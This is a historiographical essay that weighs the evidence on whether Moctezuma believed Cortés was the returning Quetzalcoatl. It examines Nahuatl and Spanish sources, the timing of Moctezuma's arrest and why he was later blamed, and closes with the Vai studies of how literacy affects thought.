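Nicholson thought so. In his 1957 doctoral thesis he called the evidence for a widespread belief in the king's return "very strong", and held that this belief had influenced Moctezuma's first dealings with the Spaniards. Two decades later he was less sure how much of the king's biography was historical, but he still thought the rulers of Tenochtitlan believed they governed in the king's name until he came to reclaim his throne. The summary of his later book in University Press of Colorado's *Mesoamerican Worlds Series* claims only that the tradition "probably played a role" in Cortés's peaceful reception.

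David Carrasco's *Quetzalcoatl and the Irony of Empire* (1982) explains the idea politically. The Mexica were newcomers who borrowed the prestige of the Toltecs to justify their rule. The irony is that a dynasty ruling on behalf of an absent king has no good grounds for refusing him the throne if he returns. This is the most attractive version of the theory because it doesn't require Moctezuma to have been credulous, only to have worried about a claimant with a better title, as a usurper's heir in Europe might.

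In his 1974 article *Quetzalcóatl-Cortés en la conquista de México*, Miguel León-Portilla, whose anthology of indigenous accounts Todorov had used, points out that several Nahua and Maya writings mention Quetzalcoatl's comings and goings in passages that have nothing to do with Cortés. Someone inventing a prophecy to explain 1519 would have had little reason to include it in such passages. But missionaries and Spanish-educated indigenous writers recorded all of these accounts after the conquest, when the story could already have spread widely.

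Stories about a Toltec leader who went into exile are probably old, since pre-conquest painted books often show rivals parting and one leading his followers away. People may also have said that he or his heirs would return, but there is no comparable evidence for the return of a god.

### Moctezuma's speech of welcome

Cortés's report of how Moctezuma welcomed him in November 1519 is the earliest text anyone can cite for the story. In it, Moctezuma says that his people are foreigners whom a lord brought to the land. The lord went home, and when he came back many years later, they had married local women and built towns. They refused to leave with him or accept his rule, so he left again, and they have always believed that his descendants would come to conquer them. Because the Spaniards come from where the sun rises and serve a great king who has known of Mexico for some time, Moctezuma concludes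 that this king "is our natural lord", in the translation printed as *Excerpt of 2nd Letter, Hernán Cortéz to Carlos V, 1519*.

"He" is Charles V. Cortés appears in the speech only as the king's deputy, and nobody in it is a god. The returning lord also differs from the Quetzalcoatl of later accounts because he has already come back once and been turned away by his own people. Cortés then writes that Moctezuma lifted his clothes to show that he was flesh and blood, and denied claiming to be a god or living in houses with walls of gold, as his enemies had said.

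Cortés reports another speech, in which Moctezuma tells his assembled lords to obey the Spanish king. They weep so much that they cannot answer for a long while, and then they all swear obedience in front of a notary. Cortés says the notary's record was among the papers he lost when he fled Tenochtitlan.

The historian Victor Frankl argued in the 1960s that Cortés made up both speeches. Frankl thought Cortés had never heard of Quetzalcoatl and only wanted to show his king a voluntary submission, and that later writers combined this invention with a native myth. Las Casas had challenged the supposed submission four centuries earlier, in a Latin treatise on Peruvian treasure unpublished until 1968. He asked how Moctezuma could have understood the terms of such a transfer so soon, and argued that a contract made in error is void. In a passage León-Portilla quotes, Las Casas also recalled a conversation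 with Cortés in Mexico City, when the two were still friends. Cortés insisted that Moctezuma had given up his kingdom, but when someone asked whether Moctezuma hadn't sent messengers with gifts, begging him to leave, Cortés roared with laughter and said yes, more than thirty times.

Las Casas was hostile to Cortés by the time he wrote this, but the joke is consistent with Cortés's reports of the embassies that tried to turn him back. In a lawsuit over the inheritance of Moctezuma's daughter Isabel, her Spanish husband, Juan Cano, stated that the lords had never met to swear loyalty or, if they had, could not have understood what they were swearing. He reversed himself in his next document. Townsend suspects someone had told him how judges would react to a challenge to Spain's right to rule.

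Another possibility is that Moctezuma was being polite and Cortés treated his words as a binding commitment. Hugh Thomas suggested this in *The Conquest of Mexico* (1993), where he compares the speech to a mistake in chess. He thinks Cortés recognised the courtesy and chose to take it literally when it suited him. In the London Review of Books, the critic Michael Wood illustrates the point with the Mexican custom of telling a guest "This is your house". In Wood's example, the European says thanks and "draws up the title deed", as if he had been given the house.

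The Nahuatl version of the speech in Book 12 can be read in the same way. Moctezuma tells Cortés that he has come to sit on his own throne, which five earlier rulers, from Itzcoatl to Ahuitzotl, only kept for him for a short while, and that the old rulers had foretold his arrival. Courtly Nahuatl was habitually deferential, so the speech may not be the abdication it sounds like. When the first Franciscans met Aztec priests in 1524, according to a friar's text written up decades later, the priests called themselves base and unworthy to look at such valiant visitors, but then said they would die before giving up their gods.

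Townsend thinks that Cortés based the speech, apart from the surrender, on something Moctezuma really said. The style is right for a Nahua lord, and "floor mats" and "flesh and blood", both from the passage about not being a god, were common metaphors in Nahuatl poetry. She also argues that Cortés could not have known so early that the Aztecs were migrants with a history of banished kings. This argument is weaker than the others, because Cortés wrote the letter in October 1520, almost a year after the meeting, and could have learned this history during his months in the city with an interpreter.

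León-Portilla takes a middle position. He thinks the speeches are very probably fiction, but that Cortés worked a real myth into them. Even if León-Portilla is right, Cortés chose to write about an absent lord and his heirs. Cortés needed every argument he could find to justify his conduct, yet he never told the king that anyone had taken him for a god.

### What people meant by teotl

Nahuas called the Spaniards *teteo*, the plural of *teotl*, and the Spaniards turned the word into *teules*. Motolinía says the name lasted for more than three years, until the friars taught people to say "Christians" instead. He thought the Spaniards who complained about losing the title were fools. Later dictionaries translate *teotl* simply as "god", but they date from after the friars had adopted the word for the Christian God.

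The Nahuatl noun *teotl* originally had a wider meaning than "god." It could also refer to a sacred object or to a person who wore a god's costume in a ceremony. *Molly H. Bassett, The Fate of Earthly Things* (Kruell 2018), a review of a book on Aztec gods, lists compounds of the word from Sahagún's encyclopedia. The sea was *teoatl*, immense or frightening water. A *teotzanatl* was a completely black bird, a *teocuahuitl* was an exceptionally sturdy tree, and *teotlalli* was desolate open country. In these words the prefix marks something as extreme or awesome, not necessarily divine.

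Bernal Díaz, who says that teotl could mean either "god" or "demon", tells a story that fits this range of meaning. Some of the Spaniards' coastal allies wanted help against a Mexica force in the town of Cingapacinga. Cortés sent them Heredia, an old Basque musketeer with a scarred face, a huge beard, one blind eye and a limp, and told him to fire into the air as he walked through the forest. The local lords spread the news that they were bringing a teule to kill the Mexica. Díaz tells this as a joke, but the lords' announcement makes little sense unless they thought of a teule as something like a dangerous sorcerer they could use against their enemies, rather than a glorious being from heaven.

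The Nahuas also needed something to call the Spaniards. They normally identified a person by town or social role, and the strangers had neither. In Durán's account, Malintzin speaks of "the leader of these men" and, a moment later, says that "these gods" kiss the envoys' hands and will eat. After the Spaniards had won, Nahuatl writers began to call first Cortés and then the viceroy tlatoani, like any other ruler. In Book 12, an angry priest refuses to hand over gold after the surrender and shouts that the teotl, the Captain, should pay attention. Cuauhtemoc calms him and returns to the word for an earthly lord. The priest seems to have used teotl for a powerful man to whom he did not yet owe obedience.

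Translation could make people sound more astonished than they were. In the Nahuatl, Moctezuma tells his men to address "our lord the teotl" courteously, but in Sahagún's Spanish he orders them to worship the god in his name. In Durán's history, a messenger reports seeing a hill or a house moving about on the sea. The Nahuatl word for a town literally means "water-hill", and the word for a boat means "water-house". Townsend suspects that the messenger said he had seen some kind of settlement, a boat, and that a translator left "water" out of both words.

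People's actions are also hard to reconcile with worship. Durán writes that Moctezuma sent sorcerers against the Spaniards, although sorcerers fought human enemies, not gods. Motolinía recalled that for five years after the conquest hardly anyone listened to the friars. When Cortés ordered the nobles to send their sons to the friars' school, many sent servants instead, expecting the newcomers not to notice.

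### Divine costumes and cups of blood

The strongest case for some kind of divine reception rests on what Moctezuma sent to the coast. In Book 12 his envoys carry "the treasure of Quetzalcoatl", which includes a turquoise serpent mask, a collar of jade, golden bells and obsidian sandals, and they dress Cortés in it. León-Portilla sees no reason to doubt this account. He thinks it explains how Cortés learned of the myth, since Cortés would naturally have asked his interpreters what the outfit meant.

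Molly Bassett, a historian of religion, accepts that Moctezuma sent the costumes but interprets them differently. She argues in *Meeting the Gods*, a chapter of the book that Kruell reviews, that the gifts were teotlatquitl, belongings of the gods. Someone who wore them could become a teixiptla, a body through which a god was present for a time. The Mexica regularly dressed captives and slaves in this way and then sacrificed them. On this reading, Moctezuma was making Cortés into a god so that he would have the option of killing him. Bassett's argument doesn't depend on whether the myth of the god's return predates the conquest, a question she sets aside.

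Kruell finds the proposal extremely tempting because it does away with the image of a helpless Moctezuma. But it is very difficult to test, since the purpose would have been secret and no chronicler mentions it. Moctezuma also had Cortés in his city for months afterward without carrying it out. The detailed descriptions of the costumes come from the least reliable part of Book 12. The Codex Mexicanus, a painted book of 1571–1590, shows the gifts, including feather headdresses and turquoise discs, along with the beads, shoes and steel-tipped lance that Cortés gave in return. But its painters worked at least fifty years after the event.

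Even Book 12 does not describe Moctezuma as certain that Cortés was a god. In León-Portilla's translation, Moctezuma acts "as if he thought" the newcomer was Quetzalcoatl. He sends the costumes of several gods, apparently to see which one the stranger will accept. In Lockhart's translation, *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 02*, Moctezuma's stewards had already approached Grijalva's ships, pretending to trade so that they could spy on them.

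León-Portilla's other main source is the Annals of Tlatelolco, which he dates to 1528. There the envoys make a sacrifice in front of Cortés and offer him blood in an eagle vessel. He flies into a rage and uses his sword to strike the man offering it. León-Portilla thinks the offering proves beyond any doubt that the envoys believed Cortés was a god. But he also quotes Andrés de Tapia, Cortés's captain, on some Tlaxcalans who came to the Spanish camp with a choice of presents. They said that if Cortés was a god who ate flesh and blood, he could eat the people they had brought. If he was a kind god, there were incense and feathers, and if he was a man, there were hens, bread and cherries. These Tlaxcalans did not know what Cortés was, and offering him a choice was a sensible way to find out. The cup of blood may have been the same sort of test, in which case the envoys would have learned something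 from his disgust.

### The omens and the two halves of Book 12

Book 12 opens with a series of omens. The first, in Lockhart's translation (*Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 01*), is a light like a tongue of fire, wide at the bottom and narrow at the top, that appeared in the sky ten years before the Spaniards came. Felipe Fernández-Armesto found in his 1992 article on Aztec auguries that the list matches omens in certain Greek and Latin works almost item by item, and that Sahagún's students had access to those works. Ancient historians often put such signs before the fall of a great city. Josephus, for example, described a star like a sword over Jerusalem and a strange light around the altar before the Romans destroyed the Temple.

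Sahagún's collaborators were well placed to borrow from such books. Kerpel's *Tlamatinime Ink* lists four whom Sahagún named as his principal "grammarians": Antonio Valeriano, Alonso Vegerano, Martín Jacovita and Pedro de San Buenaventura. They worked at the Franciscan school in Tlatelolco, which taught Latin. No other early Nahuatl account of the conquest has these omens. Diego Muñoz Camargo, writing in Tlaxcala around 1580, says that his own people had seen the signs too, but he describes the same ones, centred on the Aztec capital, so he must have copied them. After the defeat, people may well have remembered a real comet or fire and decided that it had been a warning. There is no good evidence that a fixed list of omens frightened anyone in 1519.

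The omens belong to a part of Book 12 that Lockhart thought historians should treat almost as a separate document. This part runs from the first sighting of ships to the massacre at the festival of Toxcatl and reads like a fable, with portents, talking gods and a ruler who wants to hide. The account is more like a military record from the uprising onwards. In *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 33*, for instance, men from Xochimilco and other lakeside towns arrive by canoe as though to help the Mexica, then begin carrying off women and children. The change comes where the informants, who had been young fighters rather than court advisers, could have started to rely on their own memories.

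León-Portilla notices that in Book 12 the Mexica start calling the Spaniards popoloca, or barbarians, after the massacre, and infers that this was when they stopped taking Cortés for the god. Lockhart's division suggests a simpler explanation, that the storytellers were now drawing on experience instead of hearsay, so the Mexica may have despised the Spaniards well before the massacre.

Townsend traces the unflattering story that Nahuas told about their own side in the 1550s to the tellers' backgrounds. Many of these young men came from priestly and noble families whose elders had failed to warn anybody. In Durán's account, Moctezuma rages at his diviners, calling them tricksters who claim to see inside the hills and under the water. A list of omens cleared these families of blame, because it meant that the wise men had seen the disaster coming. The families look even less to blame in another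 version, where the seers tell the truth and a proud Moctezuma ignores them. The story that Moctezuma took the enemy for a god also gave the next generation a reason why their fathers had not defended the city sooner.

Gillespie's explanation is less about blame. She thinks the Nahuas expected the past and the present to match, so an event as large as the conquest needed a precedent, and they revised their history to supply one. The story also suited the Spaniards, because it let them present the conquest as a king or his heirs taking back his property, and let priests present it as part of a divine plan. Matthew Restall complains in History Today's *The Humans Behind the Sacrifice* that when new Nahuatl manuscripts were found, scholars tended to use them to confirm the old picture of the Aztecs. Roughly the same thing happened with Book 12, which reached readers in a dozen languages through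 León-Portilla's anthology.

A motive for inventing a story does not prove that anyone invented it, and one can find a motive for almost any story after the event. The Annals of Tlatelolco is better evidence because it never mentions Quetzalcoatl, though it calls the Spaniards teteo and reports the gifts and the cup of blood. Nahuas from the town where Sahagún's assistants later worked wrote it about ten years before the assistants' first draft.

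## Moctezuma's decisions as paralysis or as policy

If Moctezuma did not take Cortés for a god, something else must explain why he let a few hundred armed foreigners and several thousand Tlaxcalans into his capital. One explanation is that he had lost the will to resist. Hugh Thomas's history, quoted on this point in *Burying the White Gods*, describes the emperor thinking of fleeing and settling on a cave in the side of Chapultepec to hide in. The other explanation is that he was following a policy, though perhaps a bad one. No one on his council left an account, so historians have to infer his reasons from his actions.

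### From the first ships to Cholula

A Spanish ship first appeared off the Gulf coast in 1517. Moctezuma knew almost nothing about the strangers, but all the sources agree that he posted lookouts along the sea after they sailed away. Schreffler recounts in *Their Cortés and Our Cortés* that on Easter Sunday 1519 a governor loyal to Moctezuma, whom Díaz calls Tendile, came to meet Cortés, bowed three times and exchanged gifts. Moctezuma's painters made pictures of the expedition, as his government routinely did to keep count of distant things. Book 12 of the Florentine Codex describes messengers reaching the court as others were leaving it. According to Díaz, by the time the Spaniards reached the capital, Moctezuma had heard so much about their standard sermon that he asked them not to preach it again.

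Todorov accepted that Moctezuma was well informed but thought he left the decisions to the gods. Moctezuma did consult priests and sages, but the one useful answer that Durán's informant remembered was that the first explorers had only come to find a route and others would return. By 1519 ships had come three years in a row. A ruler could conclude from this, without any prophecy, that killing one party might bring a larger one.

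While the Spaniards were still far away, Moctezuma could attack them, try to starve them or pay them to leave. He tried paying, with gifts and an offer of yearly tribute if they would turn back. The fatalist reading treats this offer as a sign that he had already given up, although tribute was also how the Mexica settled with cities they preferred not to fight, and a man who thinks his fall is certain has no reason to bargain over it. The offer failed, but Moctezuma could hardly have known that Cortés had defied his own governor and could not risk going home with a bribe.

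Moctezuma may also have tried force. Townsend thinks he made at least two attempts to have the Spaniards killed on the way, and that "somebody certainly gave the order to attack them". Two possible cases are Cholula, where the Spaniards said they had uncovered an ambush, and the killing of some Spaniards near the coast by Qualpopoca, a Mexica noble who collected tribute there. Cortés later burned Qualpopoca and fifteen others in the public square, and before they died they said that Moctezuma had ordered the killing. Confessions from men about to be burned are unreliable, and Cortés needed a pretext, so neither case is certain. If Moctezuma was behind them, he was using subordinates whose attacks he could disown while his envoys stayed polite.

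Michael Wood, reviewing Thomas's book in the London Review of Books, calls Moctezuma's behaviour "pure mystery" because he hesitates, welcomes Cortés and conspires against him. Wood is right that calling Moctezuma superstitious only restates the question. Wood adds that Moctezuma at one point seemed ready to resist the Spaniards even if they were gods. But the combination of gifts, delay and deniable violence is not so strange, because plenty of rulers have tried all three on an enemy they did not want to fight openly.

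### Why he let them in

By early November 1519 Moctezuma knew how Tlaxcala's war with the Spaniards had ended and what the Spaniards had done at Cholula. He could fight them in the open, cut the causeways to keep them out, abandon the city, or receive them.

Townsend argues that a battle would have ruined Moctezuma even if he had won. The Spaniards usually won on open ground, and overwhelming them by numbers would have cost more lives than anyone in the region had ever seen. The neighbouring peoples put up with Mexica arrogance in return for peace and the privilege of living close to power. If the Mexica could not win quickly outside their own capital, they had nothing left to offer. Gómara wrote something similar in 1552. He said that Moctezuma thought it dishonourable to attack "a mere handful of strangers who said they were ambassadors", but that the truest reason was that the Otomí, the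 Tlaxcalans and many others would have risen.

Gómara had no access to Moctezuma's thoughts, but his explanation fits what happened in 1521, when towns around the lake changed sides as the Mexica lost ground. It explains why Moctezuma did not fight in the fields, but not why he left the causeways open or held back for months afterwards, when the Spaniards were on an island, ate what the city gave them and had little room to use their horses.

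Custom may explain why the Mexica left the causeways open. Navarrete Linares (2020), in *Las razones de los mexicas*, argues that Mesoamerican rules of hospitality obliged the Mexica to receive the invaders in order to demonstrate their own power. This would explain why they housed the Spaniards in a palace and fed them, and it helps make sense of Gómara's remark about ambassadors. It is harder to reconcile with the many messages asking Cortés to turn back, unless the duty began only when the Spaniards had almost arrived.

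Matthew Restall's book *When Montezuma Met Cortés* makes a bolder suggestion. According to a summary in *The New Yorker* that Restall (2018) endorsed, Moctezuma was devoted to his palace zoo, saw the Spaniards as exotic creatures and hoped to learn by studying them. A review by Cañizares-Esguerra, also titled *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, mentions that the Spaniards lodged near the zoo. Moctezuma had sent painters to the coast, which fits with curiosity, but where the Spaniards lodged is weak evidence of his motive. He had also offered them tribute to stay away, which a collector would not have done. Grunberg (2022), in *Cuando Moctezuma conoció a Cortés*, a hostile review of the Spanish edition, counts the zoo among many points that need correcting and complains that Restall fills gaps in the documents with imagination. Restall's account also does not make the decision to let the Spaniards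 in a success. Eakin (2018), in another review titled *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, calls it a "monumental miscalculation".

Townsend cites Clendinnen and Hassig for the suggestion that Moctezuma was waiting for the dry season. The rains in central Mexico usually end around October, so this could explain why no army marched against Cortés in the summer, but not why the whole winter passed without an attack. A plan to trap the Spaniards in the city would fit the setting better. The Spaniards themselves feared this, and in June 1520 the Mexica did trap them there and kill hundreds as they fled. But that uprising began in response to Alvarado's massacre, and there is no good evidence that Moctezuma had planned it.

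In *Rendición, convivencia y muerte en Tenochtitlán*, Molina Villeta (2024) thinks Moctezuma knew he could kill his Spanish guests but expected thousands more to follow, perhaps under someone worse than Cortés. Diego Luis de Moctezuma, a Jesuit descendant of the emperor, had made much the same argument in the seventeenth century. He wrote that statesmen might call good policy what some historians took for weakness and foolishness. Hindsight made this easier to argue. Still, it explains the quiet months in the palace better than the other theories do, and the arrival of three fleets in three years would have given Moctezuma reason to expect more.

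All these explanations give Moctezuma motives that a European prince would have recognised. In *From the Parousia of the Gods to the Invasion* ("parousia" means the arrival of a god), the philosopher Enrique Dussel accepts that Moctezuma thought in religious terms and argues that he reasoned well within them. Dussel describes him as a good soldier but a better *tlamatini*, or philosopher, who considered three possibilities. The strangers might be ordinary men, which at first seemed least likely. Cortés might be Quetzalcoatl, come back for his throne. Or the apparent Quetzalcoatl might conceal Ometeotl, the dual power at the origin of everything, and the present age of the world might be about to end.

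If Cortés was Quetzalcoatl, Moctezuma had to give up the throne, and his people would lose nothing by it. Under either of the other two possibilities, he should join the warriors who wanted to fight, but he first had to rule out Quetzalcoatl. To find out, he offered Cortés the throne. Cortés did not take it, so Moctezuma concluded that he was not the returning god. Narváez's fleet then showed that the Spaniards were men and that more of them could follow.

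Dussel's account shows that a ruler can start from religious premises and still weigh evidence and change his mind. But it is shaky as history, because it takes the offer of the throne from the less reliable half of Book 12 and depends on a belief in the god's return that probably took shape after the conquest. Dussel also lists the strangers' disgust at food with blood among the surprises that followed the offer, although in the Annals of Tlatelolco Moctezuma's envoys had seen Cortés reject a cup of blood on the coast months earlier. And he says that the warriors had believed from the start that the Spaniards were human, so Aztecs could reach that conclusion.

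### Host or prisoner

The best evidence for a broken Moctezuma is Cortés's story that the ruler went quietly into custody within a week of receiving the Spaniards and then governed on their behalf until the spring. In his second letter, excerpted in *Cortés Decides to Imprison Moctezuma* (Fitch 2004), Cortés says that six days after entering the city he thought it safer to have Moctezuma "in my power, and not wholly free from restraint". Qualpopoca's attack gave him a justification. In *Spaniards Put Moctezuma under House Arrest*, Díaz del Castillo remembers a night of prayer, after which Cortés visited Moctezuma with five captains and two interpreters while horses stood saddled. He says Malintzin advised Moctezuma to go without any noise, because otherwise he would die where he was. If this account is right, Moctezuma could either go or call his guards and probably be the first to die. Cortés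 says Moctezuma went after more than four hours of talk, on a promise that he would keep his freedom and authority.

The historian Francis Brooks argued in 1995 that Moctezuma's arrest took place in April, not the previous November. He found it unbelievable that Cortés, if he controlled Mexico in November, would not have written at once to tell the king, especially since he had men who could build ships. Cortés's account also contradicts itself, describing Moctezuma as a prisoner at one moment and in charge at the next.

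Other conquistadors' accounts are no more consistent. In Díaz del Castillo's chapter *How our two brigantines are launched*, the captive Moctezuma asks to go hunting and sails to his usual hunting ground in one of the Spaniards' new boats. Cortés says he saw no human sacrifice while he was in the city, but Díaz says it went on every day. Tapia recalls that Cortés let nobody go as far as a musket-shot from their quarters without permission, which suggests that the Spaniards felt unsafe and did not control the empire.

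Direct evidence also places Moctezuma's arrest in April. Durán says the captivity lasted eighty days, and counting back from Moctezuma's death at the end of June gives a date of about 10 April, close to Narváez's arrival. Sworn witnesses in later lawsuits described Spanish soldiers guarding him around the clock in that period. The Annals of Tlatelolco place the arrest after Cortés learned that he had to leave for the coast. Until then, in their account, the Mexica had simply given the strangers food, water and firewood, as they would have done for any honoured guests.

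Townsend, who accepts Brooks's dating, explains why Cortés would have acted in April. A larger Spanish force under Narváez had come to arrest him, and he had nothing left to lose. Holding Moctezuma would persuade Narváez's men that Cortés ruled the country and might also prevent a rising. Cortés also had a legal reason to backdate the arrest. To present the Mexica as rebels, he needed to show that Moctezuma had submitted and accepted custody without protest well before the fighting began. An arrest in April, a few weeks before the war, would have looked like the desperate act of a man about to lose his command.

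The main objection is that three witnesses, Tapia, Aguilar and Díaz, all say the arrest came in the first days. Henry Wagner suggested in the 1940s that Díaz had copied the episode from Gómara, but Tapia wrote before Gómara published. Townsend replies that even men who hated Cortés understood that Spain's right to rule depended on this story. That is possible, but the same argument could be used to dismiss almost any number of witnesses. Seizing a ruler was also an established Spanish tactic, although Townsend doubts that the Spaniards were confident enough to try it so soon in a city of this size.

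The missing letter is weaker evidence than Brooks thought. Cortés had run his ships aground and was still waiting for an answer to the letters he had sent to Spain in July, and any new ship he sent might alert the governor of Cuba. Grunberg says that many archival documents by witnesses confirm the imprisonment, but he is answering Restall, whom he accuses of denying that it happened. Testimony that Moctezuma was a prisoner is also consistent with an arrest in April.

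Molina Villeta thinks there was no real arrest, only a pact that the Spaniards presented as a surrender. He points to the promise of freedom, to Díaz's stories of Cortés and Moctezuma laughing and cheating at a throwing game called totoloque, and to petitions by Moctezuma's descendants. One of these, written in 1547 on behalf of his daughter Isabel, says that Moctezuma lodged Cortés in his own houses, moved to other houses by choice and died in the king's service. Molina Villeta asks why Isabel, who was never on good terms with Cortés, would have supported his story if it was false, but the petition was a request to the king for property, which seems reason enough. Cortés had dropped the word "arrest" by 1534, when he was answering charges that he had mistreated Moctezuma.

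Pastrana Flores (2020), in *La entrega del poder de Motecuhzoma*, also rejects the account of Moctezuma's surrender. According to Molina Villeta's summary, Pastrana Flores argues that a tlatoani's power was sacred and that no ruler could have given it away like this. Molina Villeta replies that the situation was exceptional.

A gradual loss of freedom would fit the contradictions at least as well as either date. Moctezuma could have moved in with the Spaniards in November under some pressure, gone on ruling and hunting, and been put in irons when Narváez landed. A later date would mean he did not collapse in six days, but it would not establish his state of mind. According to Molina Villeta, Brooks himself allowed that Moctezuma might have surrendered in April because he felt he was in the hands of fate.

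### Narváez and the appeal from the roof

By most accounts, Moctezuma heard about Narváez's fleet before Cortés did. He told Cortés, though he could have kept quiet, supported one of the captains or tried to use the ships to get rid of them all. Cortés presents him as a loyal vassal who begged to help defend the country, but the other Spaniards who describe the episode, including Gómara, say he was hostile or playing a double game. In a version that Dussel quotes, Moctezuma tells Cortés of the ships' arrival so that Cortés can prepare for battle and leave as soon as possible. This is what one would expect from a host who had wanted the Spaniards gone since the previous summer. If he hoped the two forces would ruin each other, it was a reasonable gamble, but Cortés won and came back with most of Narváez's men.

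Cortés also seems to have misjudged how much of his authority was really Moctezuma's. *The Death of Moctezuma* (Fitch, 2004) reproduces a passage from Díaz in which Cortés boasts to Narváez's captains on the road about how revered he is in Mexico and how much authority he has there. When they arrive, they find no market, bad food and a city in revolt.

By the end of June 1520, Moctezuma was in irons and the Mexica were attacking the palace. He could stay silent, urge the attackers on and probably die for it, or ask them to stop. Almost all the sources say that he asked them to stop, and in Book 12 the message is that "we are not their match". The Codex Moctezuma, a painted manuscript probably from the late sixteenth century, shows him on the roof with a Spaniard holding him by a rope around the neck. If the scene is roughly accurate, his words are poor evidence of what he believed. Townsend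 thinks he may have meant them anyway, because he had seen more of both sides than almost anyone else in the city. He was right in the long run, although the Mexica drove the Spaniards out within days.

The familiar story that Moctezuma's disgusted people stoned him to death is also uncertain. Juan Cano, an enemy of Cortés and the husband of Moctezuma's daughter Isabel, told the chronicler Gonzalo Fernández de Oviedo in 1544 that a stone thrown from outside did kill Moctezuma. But he said that a man with a shield had stepped in front of Moctezuma, and that nobody would have thrown anything if they had seen who was there. Cano may have been protecting the name of his wife's family.

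Moctezuma's approach still had supporters after his death. Mazzetto (2026), in *Quetzaltecolotl y las cuentas calendáricas*, writes that the Mexica abandoned his policy of negotiation only after a civil war between a peace party and a war party. They are unlikely to have fought over the policy if it had been only one man's loss of nerve.

### Who gained from blaming him

According to Grunberg, the conquistadors never called Moctezuma a coward, and the charge comes mostly from much later writers. Díaz thought him the best king Mexico had ever had and says the Spaniards wept for him as if he had been their father. They needed Moctezuma to be willing in their accounts, so that the war could begin with his subjects' treason and not with Alvarado's massacre. A willing king could easily become a weak one as others retold the story. According to HistoryNet's review of his book, Restall holds that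 the image of Moctezuma as confused and cowardly came from early misunderstandings and the inventions of self-interested Spaniards.

Nahua writers blamed Moctezuma for different things. Olivier (2020) lists accusations in the indigenous sources that he had people worship him as a god, that he was too proud to heed the omens, and even that he became the Spaniards' lover. Olivier concludes that it is extremely difficult to judge what Moctezuma actually did. The charge of pride also fits badly with Book 12, where the omens terrify him. The disagreement among these accounts suggests that people blamed him first and found the reasons afterwards.

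Susan Gillespie took up the question in her 2008 essay "Blaming Moteuczoma", published in *Invasion and Transformation*. According to Blackwell's synopsis of the book, she sees the scapegoating of Moctezuma as a product of both indigenous resistance and accommodation under Spanish rule. Blaming him could have served both. If a single bad king lost the war, the Nahuas had not lost it through inferiority, and noble families who now worked with the Spaniards could condemn the old ruler without condemning themselves. His descendants, however, had an interest in praising him. In 1586 three of his great-grandchildren cited his loyal service when they asked the Crown for an income of a thousand ducats each.

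Nineteenth-century Mexican nationalists needed a hero and chose Cuauhtemoc, who had fought to the end. As Mazzetto explains, they made Moctezuma the only real culprit for the defeat. Kruell (2021) writes in *Moteuczoma Xocoyotzin* that Moctezuma has stood for the weak and cowardly ruler in Mexican historiography. When Todorov set out to explain Moctezuma's hesitation, readers had known that version of him for about a century.

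## Whether alphabetic writing gave the Spaniards an advantage

Todorov thought that the absence of writing was a deeper cause of Moctezuma's hesitation than his character. He called it "an important element of the situation, perhaps even the most important", a line that Greenblatt criticized in *Marvelous Possessions* (1991). If Todorov was right, illiteracy produced the reliance on ritual and the cyclical sense of time that he found at the Aztec court.

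Writers who think literacy helped the Spaniards have made three quite different claims:

- Writing changes how individuals think. Todorov held a version of this. The anthropologist Jack Goody made the general case in *The Domestication of the Savage Mind* (1977), as did the literary scholar Walter Ong in *Orality and Literacy* (1982).
- Writing carries information across distance and time. Jared Diamond argued this about Peru in *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, and Townsend argued it about printing and news in Mexico.
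- Writing gives those who have it prestige or legal force. Educated Spaniards of the sixteenth century took this for granted.

Only a change in how people think would amount to cognitive superiority, and a legal document has force only where somebody will enforce it.

### Does learning to read change how people think?

This is hard to test because most people learn to read at school, where they also learn much else. In the 1960s the psychologist Patricia Greenfield found that Wolof children in Senegal who went to school sorted pictures more flexibly and explained their choices more fully than those who did not. She attributed much of the difference to written language, but the schoolchildren had also spent years answering teachers' questions.

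In the 1970s, the psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied literacy separately from schooling among the Vai of north-west Liberia, and they reported the results in *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981). The Vai had invented their own script about 150 years earlier, with a character for each syllable, and they taught it to one another at home. According to *Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, LCHC's history of Cole's laboratory, about 20 per cent of the Vai could read the Vai script, 16 per cent had some literacy in Arabic, mostly for reading the Qur'an, and 6 per cent had learned English at school. Scribner and Cole could therefore compare people who had learned to read without schooling with people who had been to school and people who could not read at all.

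In *Literacy without Schooling*, Scribner and Cole (1978) describe narrowing the question in stages, beginning with questionnaires and tests given to more than 700 adults. The tests included sorting and verbal reasoning tasks that earlier psychologists had treated as signs of a literate mind. People with more schooling did better, but those who could read only Vai did no better than those who could not read. Arabic, unlike Vai, is written with an alphabet, but literacy in Arabic was no substitute for schooling either.

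Next they tested Goody's idea that learning to write makes people more aware of language itself. They asked people to define words, reason from the premises of a syllogism, separate an object from its name and explain what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence. Readers of Vai were consistently better only at explaining the grammatical errors. According to the laboratory's history, this was because Vai men often argued about whether a phrase in a letter was proper Vai.

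In the last stage, Scribner and Cole based their tests on how the Vai used their script, which was mainly to write letters that taxi drivers carried between towns. They taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it to someone who had never seen it, first in person and then in a dictated letter. Readers of Vai gave much more information and usually began by saying what sort of game it was, just as they began their letters by stating the subject. Experienced readers were also better at understanding sentences that a speaker had broken into separate syllables. The Vai script has no spaces between words and does not mark tone, so they had years of practice at saying strings of syllables aloud until they recognized the words.

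Literacy thus improved a few skills closely related to how people used it. Even on these tasks, some people who could not read did as well as those who could. Scribner and Cole did not rule out wider effects where people used writing more widely. The Vai had no tradition of producing texts for a large public and no traditional occupations that required reading, and Goody was mainly interested in how writing changes whole societies over centuries. The study therefore leaves open whether libraries and universities had changed European thought by 1519, but it makes it unlikely that being able to read helped a soldier adapt faster to strangers.

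Many of the Spanish soldiers could not read or write. In *The Men of Cajamarca* (1972), James Lockhart traced the lives of the 168 Spaniards who captured Atahualpa and found that some wrote with ease while others could not sign their names. Pizarro himself never learned to read. According to a legend, the captive Atahualpa had the word *Dios* (God) written on his thumbnail and showed it to Pizarro, who could not read it. If literacy produced the ability to improvise, the men who could read and write, such as Pizarro's secretary, should have been better at it than Pizarro.

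Cortés was a practised writer, and the Vai results suggest that this would have helped him explain events to a distant reader who had not seen them. His letters to Charles V do this very well. The results do not suggest that writing letters would have helped him understand Moctezuma.

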